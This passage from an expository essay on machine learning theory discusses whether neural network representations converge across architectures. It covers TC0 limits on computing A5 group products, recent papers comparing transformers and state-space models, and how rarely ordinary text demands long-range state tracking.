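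The TC0 bound limits the argument from capacity. If TC0 ≠ NC1, making a fixed-depth transformer wider will never let it compute the A5 product at every length. But Huh and colleagues do not assume fixed depth, and they suggest that each model's capacity may cap how far it converges.

Their mathematical argument also concerns a simpler target. They show that, under idealised conditions, certain models learn vectors whose similarity reflects how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. In the A5 source, no single element of the list gives any information about the product, and all 60 products remain equally likely even when all but one of the elements are known. Two models could therefore agree exactly on these pairwise statistics while one has a loss of 0 bits on the product and the other has a loss of 5.91 bits.

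### Tests of similarity across architectures

Later work has disputed how much models' representations converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider vectors raise the score expected by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger et al. corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs and measuring the similarity that remained. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

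Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth, halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether overall geometry converges, while the evidence for shared neighbourhoods is stronger.

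*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the transformers Pythia and Falcon with the state-space models Mamba and FalconMamba. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for much of the variation among the vectors, while the state-space models spread the variation more evenly across directions. In Jamba2, a hybrid, each attention layer strengthened the dominant direction and the Mamba layers that followed weakened it.

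Despite this difference, a token's vectors at similar relative depths had many of the same neighbours in both kinds of model. Facts of a given type, such as people's occupations, also took up subspaces of similar size. The agreement appeared after only 5,000 training steps, about 4% of Pythia's training, which suggests that the shared structure is mostly easy-to-learn regularities. It is therefore weak evidence about the limits of either architecture.

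*Towards Universality* (2024) also reports similar internal features in Pythia, Mamba and the recurrent model RWKV. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agree mainly in how they process their input, and much less in the computation that follows. Shared architecture explains part of the agreement, since models with random weights scored 0.864 on one similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on four models whose results are consistent with convergence that is real but depends on the architecture.

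Similar representations can also give different predictions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain all the information about an answer in a form that a particular predictor can't use. In an extreme case, the vectors for a list of A5 elements may encode every element and still be useless to a shallow circuit that has to predict their product.

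### How much of ordinary text needs state tracking

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis could be false for A5 products and still be nearly true for average text. Writers rarely describe hundreds of changes without restating the current situation. Match reports include the score after each goal, and novelists remind readers where a character is. A model then only has to track the changes since the last reminder. Programs and game records probably contain more long sequences of changes without such reminders, but even there, one line often overwrites the result of many earlier ones. The Olmo Hybrid ablations also suggest that hard state tracking contributes little to average loss, since removing negative eigenvalues hardly affected the larger models.

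Average loss is a poor way to detect a difference that affects only rare tokens. If one token in a million were the product of a long list of A5 elements, the loss of the best fixed-depth transformer would stay up to 0.000006 bits per token above the Bayes-optimal loss. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in Olmo Hybrid's scaling experiments, so the loss curves could appear to meet even if the architectures approached different limits.
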